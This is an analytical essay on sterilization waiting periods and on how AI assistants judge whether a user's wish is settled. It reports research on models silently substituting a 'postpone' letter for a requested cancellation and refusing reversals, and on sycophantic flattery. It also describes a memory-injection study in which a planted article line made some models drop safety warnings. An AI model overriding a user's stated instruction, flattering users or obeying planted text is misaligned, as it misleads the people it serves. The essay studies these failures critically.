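France makes adults wait longer, regardless of income. Under a 2001 law, a patient who wants sterilization as contraception must wait four months after the first consultation and then confirm the request in writing. A doctor may decline to operate but must say so at that first consultation, so the patient doesn't wait four months only to be refused. A study found low regret among French vasectomy patients, but it had no comparison group without a wait, so it can't show whether the wait was the reason.

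Assisted dying laws also aim to ensure that a request is lasting, because the patient can't change her mind after she dies. Oregon requires two spoken requests at least 15 days apart, as well as a written one. Belgium requires a repeated request, and adds a month's wait for patients who aren't expected to die soon. The Netherlands sets no fixed period and leaves the doctor to judge whether the request is voluntary and well considered.

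Several of these laws adjust the wait according to how much it could harm the patient. Since 2020, Oregon has waived it for people likely to die before it ends, and California cut its own wait from 15 days to 48 hours in 2022. In 2021, Canada dropped a 10-day wait for patients whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable, while requiring at least 90 days of assessment for others. The Medicaid rule makes a similar exception for premature births, but not for a woman who is about to lose her insurance or who has no other contraception she can tolerate.

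One argument for using the Dutch approach for sterilization too is that it lets a doctor consider a ten-year record, which a fixed waiting period doesn't take into account. *Mandatory Waiting Periods Before Abortion and Sterilization* (2020) similarly argues that people work through such decisions fairly quickly, and that clinicians can give more time to those who need it. But discretion also let doctors refuse Holly Brockwell four times. *Postpartum permanent contraceptive procedures*, an interview study, concludes that leaving these operations to the care team's discretion invites bias. With a rule, a patient can at least know what she has to do to be approved.

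### What waiting and refusal do

Most research on unfulfilled sterilization requests concerns women who wanted the operation right after giving birth. These women usually have several children, so they are a poor match for the woman of 27. But the research shows what happens to people who want the operation and don't get it.

Potter, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Improving assessment of demand for postpartum tubal ligation among publicly insured women*, followed 1,700 low-income women in Texas, 207 of whom wanted a tubal ligation before leaving hospital and didn't get it. Sixty-two named it themselves as the method they wanted, while the other 145 said they would have liked it after an interviewer asked. Some had run into problems with the consent form, some couldn't pay, and 14 said someone had told them they were too young.

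Three months later, 3 of the 54 women the researchers could still reach in the first group had changed their minds, compared with 25 of 130 in the second. So wishes that women had raised themselves were much more stable than wishes they expressed when asked. Across both groups, 28 women had dropped the wish, 23 had since had the operation, and 133 still wished they had had it, nearly five for every woman who had changed her mind.

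By 18 months, an estimated 12.5% of the women with unmet requests had conceived a pregnancy they would probably carry to term. At six months, 44% of those still in the study and not pregnant were relying on condoms, withdrawal or other less effective methods. A woman with an IUD would be much less likely to become pregnant.

Studies disagree about whether these women become pregnant more often than other new mothers. HCPLive's *Illegal Immigrants and the Birth Control Barrier* describes a 2010 study in which 46.7% of women with unfulfilled requests were pregnant within a year, compared with 22.3% of women who hadn't asked. But most of those women were undocumented immigrants with little access to healthcare.

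Newer studies find almost no gap in pregnancy rates. Swartz, Truong and colleagues (2025) report in *Future reproductive outcomes and contraceptive access in the first year postpartum* that 9.2% of women with unfulfilled requests became pregnant within a year, compared with 8.6% of women who had planned to use another method. Godcharles, Carney and colleagues (2025) report rates of 7.1% and 6.2% in *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests*, with only five pregnancies in the first group.

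If 9% of women refused sterilization and 9% of women in the comparison groups become pregnant, refusal has probably still led to more unwanted pregnancies. Women who ask for sterilization have usually decided against another baby, whereas many women in the comparison groups may have wanted one.

The burden also falls unevenly, since the federal wait doesn't apply to women with private insurance. In *Medicaid and Fulfillment of Postpartum Permanent Contraception Requests* (2023), which covered hospitals in four states, 53% of Medicaid patients who wanted the operation had it before going home, compared with 71% of privately insured patients. The gap shrank but didn't disappear after the researchers adjusted for age, number of children, type of delivery and other factors. The form can't explain all of the gap, because 42% of the Medicaid patients who went home without the operation had a valid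 one. Abolishing the wait would therefore help some of these women but leave others without an operating room or a willing surgeon.

Refusals aren't inevitable. *Accessibility to postpartum tubal ligation after a vaginal delivery* (2022) describes a setting where the operation didn't depend on Medicaid payment and staff had organized care to provide it promptly. Most women who asked for it got it, and in 98% of the unfulfilled requests, the patient herself had decided not to go ahead. Women there could change their minds even though they didn't have to wait a month for the operation.

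None of these studies compares later regret among similar women with and without a waiting period, so there is no direct evidence that waiting reduces regret. Indirect evidence gives the idea little support. After adjusting for age, income and other differences, Chiang and colleagues found that sterilized women on Medicaid and similar state programmes were about as likely to want a reversal as privately insured women, with an odds ratio of 1.06. If the wait prevented a lot of regret, one might expect fewer of the women on public programmes to want a reversal. But the survey recorded insurance at the time of the interview, often years after the operation, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.66, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

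Patients are divided about having to wait. *Postpartum Patient Perspectives on the US Medicaid Waiting Period for Permanent Contraception* (2025) draws on interviews with 56 women who had to wait. Some valued the time to think and the protection from pressure, and these women had often changed their minds about sterilization. Those who disliked the wait mostly still wanted to be sterilized, but often weren't. Some said the wait had given them doubts they didn't want.

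The wait may well have prevented some regret in the first group. But a woman who wants a month to think can usually take one without a law. A woman whose husband or doctor is pushing her to go ahead may need the law to get that month.

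## What an AI assistant can know about a user's settled preferences

An AI assistant can see the current conversation and sometimes notes from earlier ones, but it usually can't tell whether the user is alone, or even who is typing. By contrast, a surgeon can ask a woman's husband to leave the room before asking her whether she really wants an operation.

A family doctor who has known the 27-year-old woman since she was 17 has much more evidence of her preferences than an AI assistant does. If she asked about sterilization in 2021 and turned down an IUD in 2023, the doctor's notes show both, whatever she remembers now. An old friend has no notes, but he has seen her with other people's babies and heard what she said about children when she wasn't asking for help.

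Nearly all of the assistant's evidence comes from the woman, at the moment when she wants a letter. If she writes "ten years" and the truth is four, the assistant may find nothing in the conversation that contradicts her. It can ask follow-up questions, such as what happened when a partner wanted a family, and these help. But her answers still depend on her memory, which may understate her past doubts. She may be more open about her doubts with the assistant than with a surgeon who can turn her down, unless she expects the assistant to refuse too.

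### What stored memory keeps

Many assistants now store notes about their users. A note from 2024 could be better evidence of what a user wanted then than her recollection in 2026, because the assistant wrote it at the time. This depends on what the software keeps and later retrieves.

Some systems search old conversations for passages that resemble the current question, while others keep a running summary that the model rewrites. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of assistants over long series of tasks, describes a user who stopped liking spicy food and pork. In the running summary, the model crossed out her old tastes and added the new ones. The search-based system could not mark old passages as outdated, and the assistant using it did worse on her tasks.

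The summary is clearly better for ordering dinner, but it could be worse for judging how stable a wish is. Suppose a user's summary said "unsure about children" until 2024, when the model replaced this with "wants no children". The summary would then be right about her present wish, but a reader couldn't tell that she had ever been unsure. Judging stability requires the old entries and their dates, which are of little use in software designed to serve her current tastes.

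An assistant with memory can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tested four memory systems with four language models, found that search-based systems rarely supplied the relevant preference when a decision came up. File-based memory supplied it more often but also carried preferences into the wrong contexts. If a user once asked for a hotel without children, a careless note might record that as a general dislike of children. *AlpsBench* (2026), which used real conversations, found that models had trouble with things users only implied and with preferences that changed over time.

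### Noticing that a wish has changed

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models can follow one person's changing preferences. It contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally a life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preferences. One user, for example, likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she wants direct advice. The model must choose which of five replies suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference.

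The best of 25 models chose correctly 52.8% of the time. All 25 picked the outdated reply more often than if their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong replies, but the excess was small, averaging 29.2% of errors instead of 25%. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. The questions were also hard by design, because the researchers kept only those that five models had got wrong without seeing the history. So the models mostly had trouble working out what a user wanted at all, and slightly more trouble when it had changed.

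Newer models had the same difficulty. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, even when given only the relevant conversations. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, the scores rose by 22 and 11 points. An assistant therefore does better to ask a user whether she has changed her mind than to infer it from the events she mentions.

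Real events also predict preference changes less reliably than the simulated ones do. Some people, for example, still like Socrates after becoming chief executives. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about everyday preferences and new experiences they had planned. Of 470 planned events that took place or were under way, 17.5% came with a large shift in several related preferences. These figures aren't about having children, but in the German panel, too, most people's answers stayed the same after they entered a lasting relationship. An assistant that read "I've moved in with Tom" and concluded that the user now wanted a baby would probably be wrong.

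### How a stored preference changes the answer

Stored notes also affect what the assistant tells a user. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Remembered as Brief* with 100 everyday questions. Each came with a few saved facts about the user and two or three critical items, defined as information that could change the decision or protect the user. In one question, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator out of the rain. The critical items concern carbon monoxide, which can kill people if the generator runs indoors or near a window.

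Cahyono kept the question and the facts the same and changed only what the assistant's memory held about the user's tastes or character. In one version, the memory contained a note that the user prefers short, simple answers. In another, the assistant summarized a news article and then wrote its own notes about the user. One line in the article told AI assistants that the user wanted very short answers without warnings, which the user had never said. Two other models graded the answers, and an item counted as missing only if both found it absent.

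| Model | Critical item missing, facts only | Missing, stated preference for short answers | Missing, planted preference | Chose for the user, planted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 93% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 84% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 34% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 3% | 0% |

The last column covers 20 questions whose answer depends on the user's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. With only the facts in memory, at most 3% of answers picked an option without explaining the trade-off. After the planted line, Gemini and DeepSeek picked one without explaining it in most cases. Both had saved the planted preference as the user's own every time. Claude Haiku never saved it that way and GPT-6 Luna seldom did, so assistants can avoid this mistake.

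Under the stated preference, between 78% and 96% of the answers that dropped a critical item gave no sign of it, so the user would rarely notice the gaps. Most of the loss came from shorter answers. Notes about the user raised the share of answers with a missing item by 14 percentage points overall, but by only 3 points among answers of the same length.

Cahyono tested five inexpensive models and was the only person to check the scenarios. The study also doesn't show that people make worse decisions as a result. When another model played the user and made a plan from each answer, bad plans were about equally common whatever the memory contained. The notes described what kind of answers users like, so we can't tell from this study what effect a note such as "wants no children" would have.

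Still, the woman may well have told an assistant at some point to stop lecturing her about contraception. If it saved that as a dislike of warnings, it might not mention two years later that a surgeon can't rejoin fallopian tubes once they've been removed. Cahyono found that it partly helps to have the model list what the user must know before it reads its notes about her, and then write a short answer. In a harder version of the test, this cut the share of DeepSeek's answers that omitted an item from 47% to 19%. Instructing models not to leave out anything important mostly led to answers that included a notice that something had been left out.

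### When she changes her mind

Suppose the woman has spent months telling the assistant why she wants the operation, then asks it to write to the surgeon to cancel. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied how models handle this kind of reversal. In one scenario, a simulated executive spent ten rounds of conversation discussing Alex, a senior employee he had removed from his post. He then asked for a letter that went against the whole conversation, such as an offer to take Alex back after insisting that the removal was right.

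Six models wrote the letter in 197 of 270 total runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times, so the models were reacting to the earlier conversation rather than to the letter itself. Of the 197 letters, 71 contained unrequested changes, mostly apologies or softer wording.

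In a second scenario, a founder talked through plans to take his company public, decided against it and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses included the email he asked for. Another 36 included an email announcing a pause or a delay, and the remaining 45 left the email out.

Yang then tested what such a substitution does to people. In an investment game, 360 participants used an assistant with replies scripted by Yang to write a letter supporting a start-up. After bad news, they decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant gave 60 of them a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. Forty-five sent it, and 11 of them still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. On average, the 60 felt no more questioned by the assistant than people who had received the right letter.

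When the assistant openly argued or asked people to reconsider, only 47% to 60% sent a letter, compared with 88% when it simply complied, but every letter sent was a real cancellation. Some of these people may have been glad of the pause, since 43% of those whose assistant complied also ended up preferring to suspend. People can't react to a change they don't know about. If the woman asks to cancel her operation and the assistant writes "postpone" without telling her, she may still have a surgery date that she believes she has given up.

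Yang tested long single conversations, not memory across conversations, and the simulated users never explained why they had changed their minds. An explanation might have made the models more willing to help. Yang advises treating the assistant's picture of a user as provisional and letting her present instruction decide, using the history at most as a reason to check that she means it. Even checking can discourage people from acting, since only 61% sent a letter when the assistant merely asked whether they wanted to hear its view.

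Users can also ask an assistant in advance to hold them to a decision. One programmer in Yang's collection of public reports had told an assistant not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for some anyway, it declined, and he was pleased. The woman's notes contain no such instruction. "I'll never want children" is a forecast and perhaps a preference, but she wasn't asking anyone to ignore her if she later changed her mind.

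### How an assistant can create the stability it observes

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake of treating an old wish as freshly confirmed. Suppose a user writes in January, after a bad weekend with her sister's children, that she never wants any. The assistant saves the remark without mentioning the weekend. In March she asks about moving to a smaller flat, and the assistant says she won't need a second bedroom because she doesn't want children. She doesn't object, because she is thinking about the rent. In June the assistant rewrites its notes to say that she has consistently said she wants no children. By September it can tell a surgeon that her preference has been stable for nine months, although she has expressed it only once.

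The later entries are copies of the first, so all the entries count as one statement. Her silence in March adds very little. Even the women in Texas who agreed aloud when an interviewer suggested sterilization held that wish less firmly than the women who raised it themselves.

To avoid this, the notes would have to include the date, her own words, what prompted them, and whether she or the assistant raised the subject. Cahyono likewise recommends that memory store the source of each belief about the user. Without that information, the assistant can honestly say only that its notes record that she wants no children, not that she has confirmed it.

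The assistant may also strengthen the wish. If it responds to every mention of the wish by admiring how well she knows herself, some of her certainty in September may come from those replies. The best evidence on this is about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or praise users beyond what the facts support. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned 49% more often than people did. In one of their experiments, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI model. After eight turns, people with a sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than people with a franker one, and were about 10% less willing to make amends.

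People also trusted the sycophantic model more. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated both kinds of model as equally objective, so they don't seem to have noticed the flattery. The woman may therefore count the assistant's agreement as a second opinion when the assistant is mostly repeating her own.

In a quarrel, the user may be ignoring the other person's side, but there may be nothing wrong with her wish. The experiments also measured people's views straight after a conversation, so they don't show that an assistant's agreement makes a wish last. I expect agreement to strengthen a wish held for ten years less easily than the man's week-old liking for a design. If he asks an assistant on Wednesday whether the drawing suits him and it replies that the drawing perfectly expresses who he is, he may be surer of it by Saturday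 without having learned anything.

People with long-held wishes may be especially likely to get sycophantic answers, because they tend to state their wishes firmly. In *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’* (O'Brien, 2026), the computer scientist Daniel Khashabi says that models become more sycophantic the more emphatic the user is. O'Brien also describes work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that a chatbot was less sycophantic when it turned the user's statement into a question. A user who says "I've known since I was 17" may therefore get a less useful reply than one who asks "How can I tell whether I'm sure?"

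### What happens in real conversations

Sycophancy seems to be less common in everyday guidance than those experiments might suggest, at least for one assistant. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's AI assistant, Claude, what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in difficult conversations about relationships. The grader was a Claude model, and Anthropic didn't follow up on what users did next.

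The figure for pushback is the most relevant to the woman, since someone who has heard "you'll change your mind" for ten years is likely to argue when an assistant raises it. Changing the answer isn't always sycophantic. If she explains that she is allergic to the copper in an IUD, the assistant should drop that suggestion, but if she only repeats more firmly that she is certain, it has learned little. An assistant that gives way in both cases will sound equally convinced whether she has given a good reason or is only annoyed.

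Some people have acted on an assistant's words and regretted it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that an assistant might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimated that those in which the assistant took over decisions or actions that should have expressed the user's own values occurred in about 1 in 6,000 conversations. But the researchers found roughly 50 instances of people sending partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had written or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, and some said the message didn't sound like them.

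Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with this kind of potential for harm more often than average, but less often than average when they seemed to have acted on the assistant's words in this way. A thumbs-up at the time is therefore poor evidence that someone will be glad later. The study could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and said so. It would miss a woman who regrets an operation nine years later, so we can't estimate a rate of regret from the 50 instances.

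They do suggest a danger in the woman's letter. An assistant might write "I have never once doubted this" because it makes the letter more persuasive. The surgeon would read that as her testimony, and after signing it the woman might start to remember her past that way too. It would be safer for the assistant to ask her what happened and when, and to use her words. If she had doubts at 22 and got over them, that may even be better evidence for the surgeon than never having had doubts.

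### Predicting her regret

An assistant could also try to predict regret directly from everything the woman has written. Nobody seems to have tested such predictions about sterilization or tattoos against how people felt years later. *HorizonBench* tests whether models can recognize changes that have already happened, which should be easier than foreseeing them, and the models did poorly. A proper test of regret prediction would need detailed accounts from before the decision and interviews long after it. An assistant rarely learns how people felt later, whereas a surgeon sees some of his patients again.

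Even a good predictor would be wrong about most of the women it warned. If 60 of 1,000 women like her will regret the operation, and a system flags 80% of those 60 and clears 80% of the others, it flags 48 women who will regret it and 188 who won't. A flagged woman then has about a one in five chance of regret, compared with 1.6% for the 764 women it clears. That would be useful to know, but no existing assistant has been shown to predict regret this accurately. Until one has, an assistant that says "I think you'll regret this" is at best restating the base rate, and she would learn more from the rate itself.

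### Talking to a future self

Some researchers have tried to make the future vivid instead of predicting it. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options, such as law school and medical school. Participants described their lives and hopes and supplied a photograph and a voice recording. The system aged the face by 30 years, copied the voice, and used a language model to write the memories of someone who had taken one of the options. Participants talked to this older self for about seven to ten minutes. A control group thought the decision over in their usual way.

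Of the 38 people who met only the self who had chosen their first option, 7 switched to that option, compared with 3 of the 37 in the control group. The result for the second option was similar, and neither difference was statistically significant. The effect was clearer among people who met both selves, 34% of whom changed their choice, compared with 11% of the control group. In another group of 40, participants also met a third self, who had taken an option the system invented, and 8 of them chose that option.

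A few minutes talking with a simulated self can change what some people say they will do, but the researchers didn't check what participants went on to do or whether they regretted it. The conversations also didn't reduce people's inner conflict about the decision significantly more than ordinary reflection did. Every simulated self described a good life, because the researchers had instructed the model to show how each option could turn out well. As in Harman's examples, if someone would be glad of either path, that gladness doesn't show which one is better.

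Suppose the woman talks to a simulated 57-year-old who is happy that she was sterilized. The same software could give the same face and voice to a 57-year-old who has grieved over it for decades. Which one she meets depends on the software's instructions and on what she wrote about herself that morning, not on anything that will happen to her between 27 and 57. She would hear the same speech whether or not she is going to regret the operation, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and her estimated risk of regret should stay at 3% to 6%. If the designers had built the simulation on interviews with women who were sterilized young, those interviews would be evidence, but she could read them directly.

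She might still learn a little about what she values now from her reaction, as she might from imagining herself at 50. To do so, she would need to meet both an older self who regrets the operation and one who is glad of it, and to know that neither has lived her life.

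## How an AI assistant should weigh a user's choice against predicted regret

Even if an assistant can't foresee whether the 27-year-old woman will regret her operation, it has to respond when she asks for the letter. The companies that build assistants publish general rules on how their models should treat users' choices, and these rules partly settle how it should respond.

### What developers ask of their models

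*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, says the model should respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". In its small example, a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong. Claude can object but should then fix it the programmer's way. The document also says Claude should care about the user's "long-term flourishing", though "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

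A later passage is more relevant to the woman's request. When someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude may express concern but should accept that "this is the person's decision to make". Sterilization and tattoos are legal and much safer than climbing a cliff without a rope, so this passage supports helping with both.

Other passages favour more caution. Askell and colleagues say Claude should give a possible harm more weight if it is irreversible or the user is vulnerable, and less if the user has consented to the risk, someone else would directly cause the harm, or Claude's help makes little difference. A letter to a surgeon involves factors of both kinds, and Askell and colleagues don't specify how much each should count.

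OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI explains in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. One of the new version's five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

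A year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) put more emphasis on freedom, aiming to maximize users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. The two aims can lead to different answers. An assistant whose only aim is to leave the woman free will write the letter, while one that aims to strengthen her ability to choose might first check that she knows how permanent the operation is.

The new Model Spec also deals with regret directly, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. If a user might on reflection regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help the user think. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants replaces that person's judgment with its own.

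The angry email is an easy case, because a warning barely burdens the user, who can ignore it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are like this, with answers so obvious that a model learns little from them about hard cases. A harder example would be a well-informed adult who first thought of sterilization last week. These passages don't establish how likely regret must be before an assistant does more than mention it, or whether an assistant should skip the warning when the user has wanted the same thing for ten years.

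Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which might fill some of the gaps. But Shany points out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution contains only a few broad examples of them, such as where to draw lines on medical advice. So a user can't find out from the constitution how Claude should handle a letter to a surgeon.

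### How often people follow an assistant's advice

How careful an assistant should be with its opinions depends partly on whether people act on them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested this for the UK government's AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the model's advice and how they were feeling.

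Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. An assistant that has talked with a user for a year has far more details, so its influence may be greater.

People followed serious advice about as readily as trivial advice. The researchers had other models grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each suggested action was, and combined the three grades into one measure of the stakes. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% of people followed the advice. But hardly any of the advice reached the top of the scale, so the study doesn't show what people do when an assistant recommends surgery.

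Getting advice on a personal problem didn't make people feel better than chatting about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Within the advice group, participants whose details the model knew were doing a little better than the rest, but no better than the hobby group.

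All of this relies on participants' own reports. Some of them probably would have acted anyway, such as by booking a doctor's appointment they had been putting off. Two or three weeks is also too short to measure regret about a permanent decision. Still, the study gives an assistant a reason not to offer opinions lightly. If an assistant tells a thousand women "I'd wait a few years", many may wait, and nobody has shown that they would be better off.

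Younger participants were more likely to follow the advice, and people who ask about sterilization or a first tattoo are often young. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,000 public prompts for cases of people using a language model as an oracle, an all-knowing authority on personal questions that have no objective answer. Such use rose between 2023 and 2026 and was also more common among younger users. The paper also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, many of whom hadn't realized how often they used a model this way and were unhappy when they saw the results.

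A user who asks "Should I get sterilized?" may therefore be handing over a decision she would rather make herself. An assistant could help her more by asking what she has considered so far than by answering yes or no. The 27-year-old woman, however, has already decided and wants help with a letter, so an assistant that reopens the decision is giving her advice she didn't request.

### Help any competent adult and supply the facts

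On one view, the assistant should help any adult who seems competent, make sure she has the relevant facts, and leave the decision to her. The main argument for this view is the one against hard paternalism. It is stronger for an assistant than for a surgeon, who has at least met the patient, because an assistant would be refusing on the basis of a few typed lines and an estimated 3% to 6% chance of regret.

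The surgeon is also still a safeguard, just as he is when a friend helps with the letter. Askell and colleagues write that Claude needn't act as the last line of defence. They are discussing people who misuse Claude to do harm, but the same reasoning applies here.

Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* contains an argument that supports the same conclusion. We give senior professionals discretion partly because they are accountable. A surgeon can lose their licence or be sued by patients, whereas Claude has no licence or liability. The Institute uses this to criticize the idea that Claude deserves a professional's discretion at all, but it is a particularly good argument against letting an assistant decide which women may approach a surgeon. If the assistant writes the letter, the decision stays with the surgeon, who is accountable for it.

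Refusing would also protect few people, because a user like this woman can write the letter herself, ask a friend, use another assistant or go to an online forum. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies, with 210 participants in all, in which experts ranked advice from language models higher overall than the top-voted replies on Reddit, a large discussion site, and found it warmer and more effective. Turning her away may therefore send her to worse advice. But these ratings don't measure outcomes, and the British trial suggests that advice can look good without improving anyone's life.

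Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because many people send it similar messages and its reply therefore works like a policy. Suppose 1,000 women send the 27-year-old's message. On the earlier estimate, between 30 and 60 of them will regret the operation. If the assistant refuses, it fails at least 940 women who would have had no regrets. It protects only those of the other 60 or fewer who then give up on the operation, and most of them can write a letter without the assistant.

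An assistant can reasonably presume that an adult is competent until something suggests otherwise, as a bank or a travel agent does, even though it can't tell who is competent or even who is typing. If a user writes "my husband says I have to get this done", the presumption no longer holds, and the assistant should ask what she herself wants before drafting anything.

A better objection is that an assistant removes the effort that used to stop some people from acting on a passing impulse. Writing a persuasive letter once took an evening, and an assistant can do it in a minute. This matters little for sterilization, where getting an appointment may take weeks, but it matters more for a tattoo if the assistant can find an artist and pay the deposit before the impulse passes.

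Just supplying the facts is also harder than it sounds, because an assistant has to choose which facts to mention and how to phrase them. It can give the CREST figure both ways, as 94% without regret and 6% with regret, and say how old the figure is. Askell and colleagues describe a patient who wants to talk about a diagnosis without hearing the odds, and they want Claude to find out gently how much the person wants to know. Regret figures seem similar to those odds, so the assistant can offer them and let the person decline. But it should make sure she knows the procedure is meant to be permanent, because a woman who thinks a surgeon can simply untie her tubes hasn't understood what she is asking for.

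### Let help depend on evidence of stability

Someone might argue that the assistant should treat a ten-year wish differently from a ten-day one, just as a friend would hesitate over a plan he first heard about on Tuesday but help at once with one he had heard about for years. On this view, the more permanent the step, the longer the user must have held the wish, and the better tested it must be, before the assistant helps.

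The assistant usually gets the record from the person who wants the help. If users learn that they are more likely to get a letter by saying they have wanted the operation for ten years than by saying they have wanted it since March, many will claim ten years. In the earlier example, 60% of women who won't regret the operation have a long record, compared with 15% of those who will, so an honest record lowers a 20% chance of regret to 5.9%. If half of the women in each group who lack such a record claim to have one, the claim comes from 80% of the women who won't regret the operation and 57.5% of those who will. It then lowers the chance of regret from 20% to only about 15%.

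The rule would also penalize honesty, since the woman who admits that her wish is new gets no help, while the one who lies gets her letter. A defender could reply that someone who lies to get help is partly responsible for the result, as Askell and colleagues say of users who supply false context. That is fair to the assistant, but it doesn't protect the woman, which was the reason for asking how long she had held the wish.

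Some good wishes are new as well. The woman with the heart condition would fail the test, and so would anyone who has only recently felt free to say what she wants. If the assistant accepted only records it had stored itself, it would favour people who have used it for years with memory switched on, even though that has nothing to do with how firmly they want something.

These objections don't rule out a milder version of the view. The assistant can ask the woman how long she has wanted the operation, and use her answer to decide what else to ask, without making its help depend on it. If she says she has wanted it since spring, the assistant can ask what happened then. She might mention a diagnosis, a frightening late period or a new boyfriend who hates condoms, and each of these calls for a different conversation.

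### Slow the user down when predicted regret is high

A third approach is to delay helping people who seem likely to regret their choice, for instance by asking them to come back tomorrow or next month. A delay restricts the user less than a refusal, and sometimes it is clearly right. Waiting overnight is almost no burden and can keep someone from sending an angry email or getting a tattoo while drunk. An assistant that millions of people use could prevent a lot of misery with such short delays.

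The assistant can predict regret only from group averages, so its advice may depend on which group it uses. Suppose it suggests waiting a year whenever the chance of regret is above 10%. About 20% of the women in CREST who were sterilized at 30 or younger regretted it, so the assistant would suggest that a childless woman of 27 wait. But only about 6% of the young childless women regretted it, so if the assistant used that group instead, it wouldn't suggest waiting.

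Even if the rule uses the right comparison group, it is unfair to most of the people it delays. If 20 women in 100 will regret the operation, the other 80 have to wait because similar women came to regret it. Doctors also rely on averages, but mostly to inform patients. When a woman hears that young mothers often regret sterilization, she can adjust the figure for what she knows about her own marriage. If the assistant uses the same figure to impose a delay, it ignores what she knows.

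A rule based on average regret could also burden the wrong people. In CREST, regret was most common among young women who had recently given birth, so such a rule would delay new mothers first, even though they risk another pregnancy while they wait, as some of the Texas mothers found.

A pause makes more sense when the assistant can identify an influence on the user's decision that will soon pass, such as a sleepless week after a funeral or a clinic's discount that ends at midnight. A 27-year-old user will also get older, but that takes years, and the assistant learns nothing by waiting.

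Mistakes here do more harm when a widely used assistant makes them. Suppose that three in ten surgeons would turn the woman away, and that their decisions are independent. Her chance of being refused by three in a row is then 2.7%. If she asks the same assistant three times, she will probably get the same answer each time, and so will every woman who describes herself in the same way. A cautious rule in a popular assistant could therefore slow down a whole group of people, rather than just one surgeon's patients.

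An assistant that slows someone down must tell them so. Askell and colleagues object to a model that quietly gives less help than it could, and OpenAI objects to one that privately decides what a user really wants. Even an open question made people in Yang's experiment less likely to cancel, so the assistant should ask once and accept a clear answer.

Taken together, the arguments favour helping any competent adult as a general rule. They also support asking about the past when that serves a purpose, and suggesting a short pause when the assistant can name a temporary reason for one. Predicted regret alone seems too uncertain to justify more than offering the figures.

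### What each kind of help requires

An assistant should require more evidence before giving help that leads directly to an irreversible step than before giving help that leaves the user almost where she was. It should also require more evidence when fewer people are left to catch a mistake.

| Kind of help | Who can still catch a mistake | What the assistant needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the operation, or how tattoo removal works | The user and everyone she deals with later | Only the question |
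| Comparing it with reversible options | The same people | Her reasons, such as why she has ruled out an IUD |
| Drafting a request to a surgeon | The surgeon, who will examine her | Her own account of events, and a sign that she knows the operation is permanent |
| Booking a consultation | The surgeon | A clear instruction given now, with the date and price confirmed |
| Booking and paying for the procedure itself | Perhaps only the person who carries it out | The same, plus the cancellation terms and no sign that the user is drunk, under pressure or in shock |

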